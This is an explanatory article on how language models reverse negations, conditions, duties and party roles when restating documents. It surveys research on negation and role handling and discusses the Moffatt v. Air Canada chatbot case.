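# Polarity and role-inversion errors when language models handle high-stakes documents

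## What is a polarity or role-inversion error?

A polarity or role-inversion error occurs when a restatement of a document keeps the subject and most of the words but reverses the meaning. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make this error when they summarise a contract, explain a drug label or answer a question about a regulation. The output reads well and names the right people and things. Only a small part is wrong, but that part may determine who has to pay or whether a patient may take a medicine.

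A clause from an imaginary supply contract shows how little it takes:

> The Supplier shall not be liable to the Customer for indirect loss unless the Supplier was grossly negligent.

Indirect loss is knock-on damage, such as a lucrative order that the Customer misses because a part came late. The clause prevents the Customer from claiming for that loss unless the Supplier was grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in an ordinary slip.

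Three of the edits below alter this liability clause. Its "shall" doesn't require anyone to do anything, so the fourth edit uses a clause that imposes a duty: "The Supplier shall notify the Customer of a data breach within 24 hours."

| Edit | Resulting sentence | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties | The Customer shall not be liable to the Supplier for indirect loss unless the Customer was grossly negligent. | The Customer, which acquires a protection | The Supplier, which loses its own |
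| Drop "not" | The Supplier shall be liable to the Customer for indirect loss unless the Supplier was grossly negligent. | The Customer after an ordinary mistake, the Supplier after gross negligence | The Supplier after an ordinary mistake, the Customer after gross negligence |
| Change "unless" to "if" | The Supplier shall not be liable to the Customer for indirect loss if the Supplier was grossly negligent. | The Supplier after gross negligence, the Customer after an ordinary mistake | The Customer after gross negligence, the Supplier after an ordinary mistake |
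| Change "shall" to "may" | The Supplier may notify the Customer of a data breach within 24 hours. | The Supplier, which may stay silent | The Customer, which can no longer insist on a warning |

Dropping "not" and changing "unless" to "if" both excuse the Supplier where it behaved worst. Dropping "not" also makes the Supplier pay for an ordinary mistake, while changing "unless" to "if" leaves the clause with no rule for one, so the general law of contract applies.

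Making both edits at once gives "The Supplier shall be liable to the Customer for indirect loss if the Supplier was grossly negligent", which is close to the original but not identical, because the original only lifts a protection and leaves the Customer to prove a claim, whereas the new sentence imposes liability outright. Even so, the example shows that a fair paraphrase can change both words, so counting changed words will not show whether the meaning has been reversed.

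### The kinds of inversion

"Inversion error" is a convenient umbrella term for outputs that reverse who owes what, whether something holds, or when it holds. The four edits correspond to its main classes.

Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something. Dropping a "not" reverses it, and so does changing "excludes" to "includes". *CONFIT* (2021), a study of automatic summaries of conversations, has a separate category for negation errors, such as changing "Justin likes books" to "Justin does not like books".

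A role-inversion error swaps the participants in a relation. In another *CONFIT* example, Mohit asked Darlene about a test, but the model's summary said Darlene asked Mohit. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) classifies such swaps as entity errors, a category that also includes names that are simply wrong, so its entity-error counts combine both. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave models bare facts to turn into sentences. Given the fact that Ferdinand d'Este voiced a character called Rákosníček, a small model, Gemma 4 E2B, wrote that Rákosníček voiced d'Este.

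The word order of a sentence can change without inverting the roles. "The Customer cannot recover indirect loss from the Supplier unless the Supplier was grossly negligent" puts the Customer first without changing either party's role. Kochelka and colleagues had to explain this in the instructions for the model that graded their outputs, because in Czech and Slovak word endings often show who does what, and the subject can correctly follow the object.

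A modality flip turns a duty into a permission or the reverse. Both directions matter: a landlord who "may" end a lease has a choice, and one who "must" end it has none. (Duties and permissions also have a logic of their own, which regulations bring out.)

Condition inversion reverses when a rule applies, for example by swapping "unless" for "if", "before" for "after", or "below" for "above". A similar error is to reverse an implication, such as by changing "if the Supplier was grossly negligent, it is liable" to "if the Supplier is liable, it was grossly negligent". *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into formal logic, lists this reversal among its error types, along with added or missing negations and confusion of "all" with "some". Part of that list comes from a 2008 analysis by Barker-Plummer and colleagues of 604,000 wrong translations by human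 students.

Two other changes are related, although they do not always reverse a rule completely. A change of scope alters how much a rule covers. If the clause protected the Supplier against "all indirect loss" and a summary has "some indirect loss", the protection becomes narrower and its extent unclear. A synonym can also change the scope. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, point out that in Quebec law an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" may also move by human force, so replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" in an insurance clause extends it to bicycles.

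A change of threshold turns a minimum into a maximum. If the Supplier must give "at least 30 days' notice" of a price rise, the Customer has at least 30 days to react. Changing this to "at most 30 days' notice" would let the Supplier give only one day's notice. A flipped threshold is also a condition inversion when the number determines whether a rule applies, as when a drug is unsuitable below a certain level of kidney function.

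### Fabrication, omission and wrong citation

Models also make other kinds of mistakes with documents, which the supplier clause can illustrate. A summary that says the Supplier's liability is capped at £1 million contains a fabrication, because the clause has no cap. A summary that leaves out the words about gross negligence contains an omission. This may do as much damage as an inversion, since a Customer who reads it will think they have no claim even against a grossly negligent Supplier. A summary that states the rule correctly but cites clause 14 instead of clause 12 contains a citation error.

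These errors differ in how the summary compares with the source. A fabricated statement appears only in the summary, and an omitted exception appears only in the source. With an inversion, the source and summary have corresponding statements that use nearly the same words but conflict.

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source document, whether or not the document is true. Kochelka and colleagues asked models to restate deliberately false statements, including that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 2013. Llama 4 Scout gave the correct year, 1620, so its output was true but unfaithful. Faithfulness is what matters for a contract, because the parties agreed to the clause as written, even if it differs from the usual one.

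Entailment makes the idea more exact. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. The supplier clause does not entail any of the three altered versions in the table, and none of them entails it. With the modality flip, entailment holds in only one direction. "Shall notify" entails "may notify" when "may" means only permission, but permission does not entail a duty. Similarly, "all" entails "some" if there is something for "all" to cover, but "some" does not entail "all".

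Existing terms for model errors cover inversions but don't separate them from other mistakes. Researchers usually call plausible output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Inverting a clause in a contract the user has pasted in is an intrinsic hallucination, but so is miscounting the letters in a word from the prompt. Beauchemin and colleagues had law students mark errors in insurance clauses that GPT-4 had simplified, classifying them as hallucinations, omissions, inconsistent terms or "confusions". Inversions would fall under confusions, along with every other mismatch between the source and the simplified text.

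Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed the tests used to evaluate hallucination detectors and found that many have only two labels, hallucinated or not. These tests give contradictions and unsupported additions the same label, so their hallucination rates don't measure how often inversions occur.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the harm an inversion can cause. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family.

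According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who needed to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The airline's policy page, which the answer linked to, excluded "requests for bereavement consideration after travel has been completed".

Both texts concern a request for the same fare after the journey, but the chatbot's answer allowed what the policy ruled out, which makes it a polarity inversion. The current version of the page, Air Canada's *Bereavement travel*, still rules out refunds for past travel. Passengers have seven days after their return to send proof of the death, but they have to make the request itself before the trip. The page has no 90-day window. If the 2022 version had none either, the chatbot's answer also contained a fabrication.

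Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Air Canada refused. A representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found negligent misrepresentation and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees.

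The case is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Beauchemin and colleagues describe it as an AI chatbot hallucinating an answer, but the tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine *National*, quotes an airline spokesperson who said the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available. If so, a simpler program gave the wrong answer. The decision shows that an inverted rule can mislead a careful customer and that a company can owe money for it, but not how often language models invert rules.

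### Spontaneous and planted errors

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how the model learns in training to predict the next token from the tokens before it. When a user asks for a summary of the supplier clause, the model computes at each step which token is likely to come next, given the contract, the request and the summary so far. After "The Supplier shall", either "not" or "be" would be grammatical. This basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the clause, although a developer can add such a comparison.

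That explains little more than how an inversion is possible. Kalai and colleagues warn against reading too much into word-by-word prediction, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. How often inversions happen has to be measured, and two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Spontaneous errors are those a model makes while summarising, extracting, translating or answering. Planted errors are those researchers insert into a text to test whether a model or an automatic score detects them. For example, in *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) planted edits in Quebec statutes, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), and grouped them by legal effect.

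Language models sometimes invert relations spontaneously. Kochelka and colleagues had nine models with downloadable weights turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages, and used another model, Kimi K3, to label the errors. Kimi K3 labeled a relation as reversed in 0.4 to 0.8 percent of outputs from the large models and 2.6 to 2.9 percent from the small ones, depending on whether the generating model had classified the facts as true, altered or fictional. These statements were much shorter and simpler than a contract.

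In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) studied harder material, 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture translated from Pali by four leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agent or role errors and negation or polarity errors were among the five dominant kinds of major error. But a panel of models judged only the 1,203 translations that a numerical measure placed furthest in meaning from three human translations. A translation that omits a single "not" may still score close to the human ones, so the audit could well have missed some inversions.

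Planted errors are useful because researchers know exactly where each one is and can make as many as they need. But Belikova and Rykov note that success on planted errors does not necessarily carry over to the errors that models make. They also describe a middle case, in which researchers provoke genuine errors, for instance by withholding text that a model needs for its answer. The model makes these errors itself, but how often they occur depends on how researchers provoke them.

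Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, used a model to turn 714 sentences from requirements documents into formal access-control rules, which determine who may do what in a computer system. They then tested a check that translates each rule back into English and uses a model to judge whether the source sentence states it. Among planted errors, the check caught all 120 swaps of permission and prohibition, which are polarity errors, and 94.6 percent of 650 errors of six kinds.

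The extracting model's own output contained 31 errors, and none was such a swap. In 18 of them, the model reduced a permission or duty to a statement of what belongs to what. Seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, four dropped a condition, one named the wrong object, and one came from an empty sentence. The check and simple fixed rules together found 26 of the 31 errors. Three of the five they missed were dropped conditions.

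The perfect score on planted swaps is good evidence that the check can detect them. It doesn't show that models swap permissions and prohibitions on their own, and the model never did so in these 714 short sentences. A true rate of up to about 0.4 percent would still be compatible with seeing none.

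## How reliably do language models process "not"?

Language models handle "not" well in some tasks and badly in others. Some small models keep almost every "not" when they translate a sentence, but often give the same answer to a question and its negation. The risk of error when a model summarizes or explains a contract depends on whether the task is more like translating or more like answering questions.

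In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that models of the time, such as BERT, did not reliably distinguish test sentences from their negated versions. CondaQA, a reading-comprehension test about negation, followed in 2022. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested larger models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT. These models often overlooked negation, missed the meaning of negative words and failed to reason with negated statements. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) note in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* that the larger models in the 2023 study did as badly as the smaller ones or worse. Only instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, eased the problem.

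### Answering a negated question

Newer models still have trouble with "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a test from pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" They took the plain questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts about the world, logical reasoning and pictures. They used fixed grammatical rules to write up to four negated versions of each, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

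GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, screened the resulting 126,756 pairs and rejected 17 percent, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. The researchers reserved about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs for the final test.

The scoring covered only questions that a model had first answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the model then gave the same answer to the negated version. If the answer had changed, Luna also judged whether the new one was the right kind of thing, such as another city. Luna was one of the eight models tested, so it graded some of its own answers, but its judgements on another model's answers matched the majority judgement of human checkers 96 percent of the time.

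| Model | Plain questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

The figures for Llama and OLMo exclude the two picture benchmarks because those models read only text. On the four text benchmarks alone, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in about 58 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 45 percent.

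When a model changed its answer, the new answer was of the right type in 87 to 98 percent of cases. A model asked what is not the capital of Spain would typically either name another city or repeat "Madrid".

Repetition became more common as a model's confidence in its original answer rose, though the strength of this link varied between models. Each model also tended to give the same default answer to many negated questions of the same type. A model that usually answers "Paris" will do well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" and badly on "What is not the capital of France?" In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare, repetition was more common when the default answer matched the original one.

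These questions are odd, however. Someone who types "What is not the capital of India?" may well have made a slip, and "New Delhi" could be a sensible guess at what they wanted. Yoon and colleagues told the screening model to accept unnatural questions as long as they were grammatical. One of the six benchmarks is less open to this objection because it uses unfinished statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where the "not" is harder to read as a slip. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its original answer in 56 percent of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 49 percent.

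### What happens inside the model

Yoon and colleagues also examined how four of the open models arrive at an answer. A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer, every token has a representation, a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and neurons then transform the information at each token. The model converts the representation of the prompt's last token into a score for every possible next token.

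The researchers used activation patching to find out which parts matter. They ran a model on the plain question and on the negated one, and recorded its internal numbers each time. Then they reran one of the questions, replacing one part of those numbers with the corresponding part from the other run. If this moved the model's preference back from "Paris" towards "Madrid", that part carried some of the effect of "not".

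They measured how far a patch moved the preference as a share of the whole difference between the two questions. Suppose "Paris" leads "Madrid" by 3 points on the negated question and trails it by 5 on the plain one, a difference of 8. A patch that cuts the lead from 3 points to 1 has moved the preference by 2 points out of 8, or 25 percent.

In Gemma 3 12B, the main model they studied, negation worked roughly as follows when it succeeded:

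1. In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" passes to the words that name the category of answer, such as "the capital of". Patching this route moved the preference by 15 percent.
2. In layers 22 to 25, information passes from the category words, and from other words in the prompt, to the last token. Patching either route moved the preference by 22 percent, while patching the direct route from "not" to the last token moved it by only 1 percent.
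3. At the last token, some attention heads draw less on the word "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
4. Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
5. Certain neurons favour a particular city, such as "Paris", over the others.

The change that reaches the last token is similar across questions. It acts as a general signal to negate and does not specify the new answer. Subtracting the average change from the representation returned Gemma 3 12B to its original answer in up to 49 percent of cases. This worked much less well in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, so the evidence for this account comes mainly from the Gemma models.

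A person who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain can use that knowledge to rule Madrid out. Classical accounts of human negation describe a similar process, in which people first represent the plain statement and then revise it. In Gemma 3 12B, the neurons tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. Knowing the answer well therefore doesn't help the model to exclude it, and may make it harder to suppress.

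Suppression still occurs when the model fails, but it is weaker. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B normally gives about 37 percent of its attention to words such as "Spain". Under negation, that share fell to 9 percent when the model changed its answer, but only to 17 percent when it repeated its original answer.

Weak suppression does not appear to explain all the failures. The researchers strengthened suppression in 606 cases in which the model had repeated its answer, by cutting off the contribution that five heads took from words like "Spain" and doubling the effect of negation on 256 neurons. The model still gave its original answer in 58 percent of these cases. The researchers also found no sign that these heads retrieved the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes. The link between confidence and repetition therefore remains a correlation without a proven cause.

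Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, offer a different explanation. They gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores of two endings, one right and one wrong. The right ending scored higher for 92 to 97 percent of plain sentences but only 45 to 58 percent of negated ones, where guessing would give 50. Yet in at least 95 percent of pairs, adding the negation shifted the scores toward the right ending, though not always enough to put it ahead.

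The researchers traced much of the failure to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often appear with the negated one, such as "bird" after "fly". When they disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64 and 69 percent. They also found that the middle layers usually build a meaning for the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". Models less often suppressed the negated idea directly.

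Zhou and colleagues argue that the model works out the negation but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues locate the weakness in the negation process itself. Both explanations may be partly right, since each group's intervention corrected fewer than half of the errors. Both groups agree that the model registers the word "not" even when it gives the wrong answer.

### Training models to respond to "not"

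If a model already shifts in the right direction but not far enough, training could amplify the shift. Yoon and colleagues designed a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT, to do this. (A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token.) For each pair of questions, they calculated a set of target scores:

target score = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

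When β is 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the effect of "not". The method uses the smallest β that puts some other answer ahead of the original by a set margin. That margin is the original answer's lead over the second-ranked answer on the plain question, so a more confident answer requires a larger correction.

Suppose a model scores "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question. On the negated question, it scores "Madrid" 8 and "Paris" 7, so it still answers "Madrid". Negation has lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1. Multiplying those changes by about 2.67 and adding them to the plain-question scores gives "Madrid" 4.67 and "Paris" 8.67, which reverses the original 4-point lead. Training then moves the model's scores on the negated question towards these values, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

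The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one of their factual benchmarks and tested it on the other five. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative answer. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of an alternative answer relative to the original.

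| Training | Changed its answer | New answer was the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The last column gives the share of answers other than the most common one in each category. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to repeat a few alternative answers. With the other two standard methods, the model avoided the original answer but often replaced it with an answer of the wrong kind. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7 percent.

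ALiT did not remove the model's bias toward certain answers, though. When the original answer was also the most common answer under negation, ALiT raised the share of answers that changed only from 34 to 40 percent. (The researchers must have averaged this breakdown differently from the table, because ALiT's overall rate is higher than its rate in either group.) They also trained only one model with the method and didn't test whether it became better at preserving a "not" when restating a text.

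### Translating a negated sentence

Translation tests that ability more directly. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six small open models translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They made an opposite-polarity version of each of 216 sentences from a standard translation test, such as "Schneider did not testify via videolink". GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, then judged whether the translations kept the polarity of the main clause.

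All six models preserved negation in at least 97 percent of translations from English and at least 93 percent of translations into English. The failures included translations with a missing main clause or an unclear meaning, so the share of inversions may be lower than the failure rate.

The researchers also tested shorter sentences, such as "She is not at the store", and used a simple program to look for negative words in the output. Chinese sentences appeared to cause the most failures, with the program finding as few as 88 negations in 100 translations. The researchers inspected one set of 600 translations from Chinese into English. Of the 49 apparent failures, 44 had expressed the negation in another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear", leaving five, or less than 1 percent of the set.

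Four of the six models also appear in the study by Yoon and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer to 71 percent of negated questions, the worst result among the eight models in that study. In translation, however, all four shared models kept the "not" in all 100 short English test sentences, so a general failure to process the word can't explain their trouble with negated questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then showed that the models represent negation separately from the rest of a sentence. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of negated sentences and of the same sentences without negation. Adding this difference during translation made the model insert a negation, and subtracting it made the model remove one. For Gemma 3 12B with English sentences, adding it worked in 99 percent of cases and subtracting it worked in 95 percent. A difference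 calculated from English also reversed the meaning of sentences in the other languages. It affected meaning as well as the word "not" itself. In one Chinese example, subtracting it changed "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate".

As a control, the researchers added random changes of the same size. These typically inserted no negations, but for some models and languages they removed a negation in up to 8 percent of cases. A disturbance inside a model may therefore remove a "not" more easily than it adds one. This experiment did not test whether models' errors in ordinary use are lopsided in the same way.

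### Agreeing with a negated statement

A third kind of test asks a model to judge a negated statement, and here the scoring needs care. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and could easily break into a business where he has worked. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

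- "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery."
- "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store."
- "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store."

Elkins and Chun scored every answer as for or against the act. Disagreeing with "They should rob the store" counts as opposing the robbery, while disagreeing with "They should not rob the store" counts as supporting it. Across all the dilemmas, the eight small open models supported the act in 29 percent of answers to the "should" version and 80 percent of answers to the "should not" version. Elkins and Chun conclude that the models respond to "rob the store" and ignore the "not".

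The result looks less dramatic when the votes are converted back into answers. The open models disagreed with 71 percent of the "should" proposals and 80 percent of the "should not" proposals, so the "not" made little difference to their answers. They may have ignored it, or they may have tended to disagree with whatever they were shown. The study measures inconsistency as the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support across the four proposals. A model that always answered "disagree" would be scored as giving 0 percent support on one proposal and 100 percent on another, the worst possible result.

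Many language models favour one answer to yes-or-no questions. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models such questions about what follows from words like "probably" and "might". To expose this bias, they calculated accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was right and where "no" was right, and used the lower figure as the score. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine models scored above 50 percent, the level expected from random guessing.

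Treating "should" and "should not" as opposites is also logically problematic, because someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required can disagree with both without contradiction. This is a reasonable position on a moral dilemma, and Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas they considered ambiguous.

The proposal about not saving the daughter is even harder to interpret. The open models disagreed with proposals of this type 97 percent of the time, which counts under the scoring as near-universal support for the act, here robbery. But a person might disagree just because they think the parents should find some way to help her. The commercial models responded more to negation. The American ones disagreed with 75 percent of the "should" proposals but only 40 percent of the "should not" proposals.

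The wording of a question can also make a correct reading look like an error. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that begin "Is it incorrect that" with ones that begin "Is it not correct that". Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78 percent correctly when a prefix carried the negation, as in "incorrect" or "invalid", and 21 percent when the word "not" did. A score so far below 50 percent suggests the model often read the question the opposite way. The researchers point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can be a rhetorical question that invites a "yes", and many English speakers would take it that way.

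Some of their marking is also disputable. Given "Savir might be at the party", their answer key marks as false the claim that Savir will probably be there, although the sentence leaves the probability open. This problem disappears when the question is whether it is "invalid to conclude" that Savir will probably be there. Gemma 4 31B scored about 100 percent on questions about whether conclusions were valid or invalid, in both the plain and negated versions.

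### Which task does a document resemble?

When a model translates a sentence containing "not", it can carry the word over into the translation without working out what follows from it. When it answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", the output contains no "not", so the model has to use the negation to find a correct answer. It also has to avoid Madrid, which is wrong here but strongly associated with "the capital of Spain".

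Work with documents involves both restating negations and drawing conclusions from them. To restate "The Supplier shall not be liable to the Customer for indirect loss", a model can mostly carry the negation over, as in translation. To answer a customer who asks "Can I claim for the order I lost?", it must turn "not liable" into "no" and then check the exception for gross negligence. "Which losses can I not claim for?" is even closer to the questions that gave models trouble. Models probably make more polarity errors when answering questions about a contract than when paraphrasing it one clause at a time, but none of these studies tested that on contracts.

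The repetition rates of 37 to 71 percent therefore don't show how often a summary will lose a "not". They are more relevant to questions about a contract, because the problem persisted even when a model had a text to consult. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 61 and 68 percent of cases on the two logical-reasoning benchmarks, which come with supporting text. In a summary, a model's memory could interfere where a clause departs from the usual rule, much as Llama 4 Scout corrected the date of a battle that it was supposed to restate. The translation results are a better guide to summaries, but they come from single sentences, and summarizing also involves choosing, combining and shortening clauses.

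Step-by-step reasoning might help, because it lets a model write out what the negation implies before it answers, but there is little evidence either way. Yoon and colleagues do not say whether their models reasoned before answering. Nguyen and colleagues switched reasoning off for the Qwen models, and Hasan and colleagues switched it off or used the lowest setting wherever they could.

Elkins and Chun compared versions of the same models with and without reasoning. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means perfect consistency, Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it, and Kimi K2 scored 0.39 and 0.32. But the versions may also differ in their training, and the required output format put the decision before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to give a decision before working through the question. The scoring problem also applies here, because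 a model that reasons may just be less likely to disagree with everything.

None of these studies tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 still had difficulty with negated questions, so the problem lasted well beyond the small open models, but it is unclear from these studies whether the successors to those two models have it too.

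## Why do models confuse who does what to whom?

A model that translates "The Supplier shall not be liable" can copy the "not", but no single word shows who owes what to whom. A reader has to work that out from word order, small words such as "by" and "to", and, in many languages, word endings.

Linguists call the participant who carries out an action the agent, and the one acted upon the patient. In the active sentence "The Supplier indemnifies the Customer", the Supplier is the agent, who promises to cover the other party's losses, and the Customer is the patient. The passive sentence "The Customer is indemnified by the Supplier" reverses their order but keeps their roles. "The Customer indemnifies the Supplier" swaps the roles, so it is a role inversion.

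A reader can often get the roles right without following the grammar. In most active English sentences, the first participant named is the agent. Readers can also rely on what usually happens, such as bartenders blending cocktails. To find out whether a model follows the grammar, researchers have to write sentences in which these shortcuts fail.

### Do models register roles at all?

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, on unfinished sentences from a study of human brain responses. For example, "served" is a natural ending for "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but an odd one if the customer and the waitress are swapped. The larger version gave the ending a higher probability in the sentence it fits than in the reversed one for 86.4 percent of items, and the smaller version did so for 75.0 percent.

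The preference was often tiny. When Ettinger required a difference of more than one percentage point, the figures fell to 43.2 and 31.8 percent. Among people who completed the same sentences, the share choosing a given ending differed by 23 points on average. Still, BERT did better with roles than with negation. It never preferred the true ending for simple negated sentences such as "A robin is not a".

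In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which had learned only to predict words. They compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their passives ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and their reversals ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the representation of the original sentence was closer to that of the reversal than to that of the passive. People who rated the same sentences judged the original to be more similar to the passive.

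This suggests that comparing overall representations is a poor way to spot swapped parties, which is a problem for automatic scores that rely on such comparisons. It doesn't mean that the models misread the sentences. Predicting the next word depends on grammar and wording as well as meaning, so a representation has to reflect all three, while people asked about similarity probably think mainly of meaning.

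Role information could also sit in a small part of a model. To look for it, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical structures, including awkward ones such as "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They then trained simple classifiers to tell whether two sentences assigned the same roles. Classifiers that used the sentence representations mostly scored below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

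Attention heads, which carry information between words, gave better results. A classifier using the best head in BERT scored 79 percent, and its accuracy hardly changed when the two sentences had very different structures. In this head, the verb drew more on the agent than on the patient in most structures. The researchers could run this analysis only on BERT, because the other three models cannot draw on later words in a sentence. BERT therefore extracts who did what, but this information has little influence on its overall representation of the sentence. The study excluded models further trained on human preferences, such as those behind chatbots.

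### Passive sentences

Some newer models still misread simple passive sentences despite that further training. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested eight open models that accept both text and images. In the text-only part of the study, a model read a sentence about a person in red and a person in blue and chose which of them performed the action. Either person could plausibly push the other, so the model couldn't use plausibility to choose. The table shows the results for English passives, which mention the person acted on before the person acting.

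| Model | English passives read correctly |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% |

Each score is based on only 22 or 24 sentences, but Qwen3-VL-8B's is so far below 50 percent that the model must usually have taken the first-named person as the agent. MiniCPM's score is harder to interpret because the researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they reversed the answer options. Qwen3-VL-8B did much better with English passives when it had to judge whether they matched a picture, so it could use the grammar in some settings.

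A perfect score in English did not guarantee one in other languages. Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly read only 36.4 percent of German sentences that named the patient (the one acted on) first. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B scored 100 percent in all six languages.

Abtahi and Maksud also tried telling models to identify the agents before deciding whether a sentence matched a picture. This didn't reliably help, and on one set of Japanese sentences it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 62.5 to 54.2 percent. But the models still had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out the steps.

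How well a small model handles a passive may also depend on whether the verb is familiar. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models a made-up verb, "blork", using only active sentences, then tested them on passives. In one experiment, white things such as eggs and pearls blorked red things such as tomatoes and rubies, a pattern that fits no English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which loosely fits verbs such as "shelter".

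People coped with both active and passive sentences, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two by about 16 to 1 in the first experiment and 5 to 1 in the second. Each experiment included 40 participants after Wilson and Frank excluded 16 people from the first and 22 from the second, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern.

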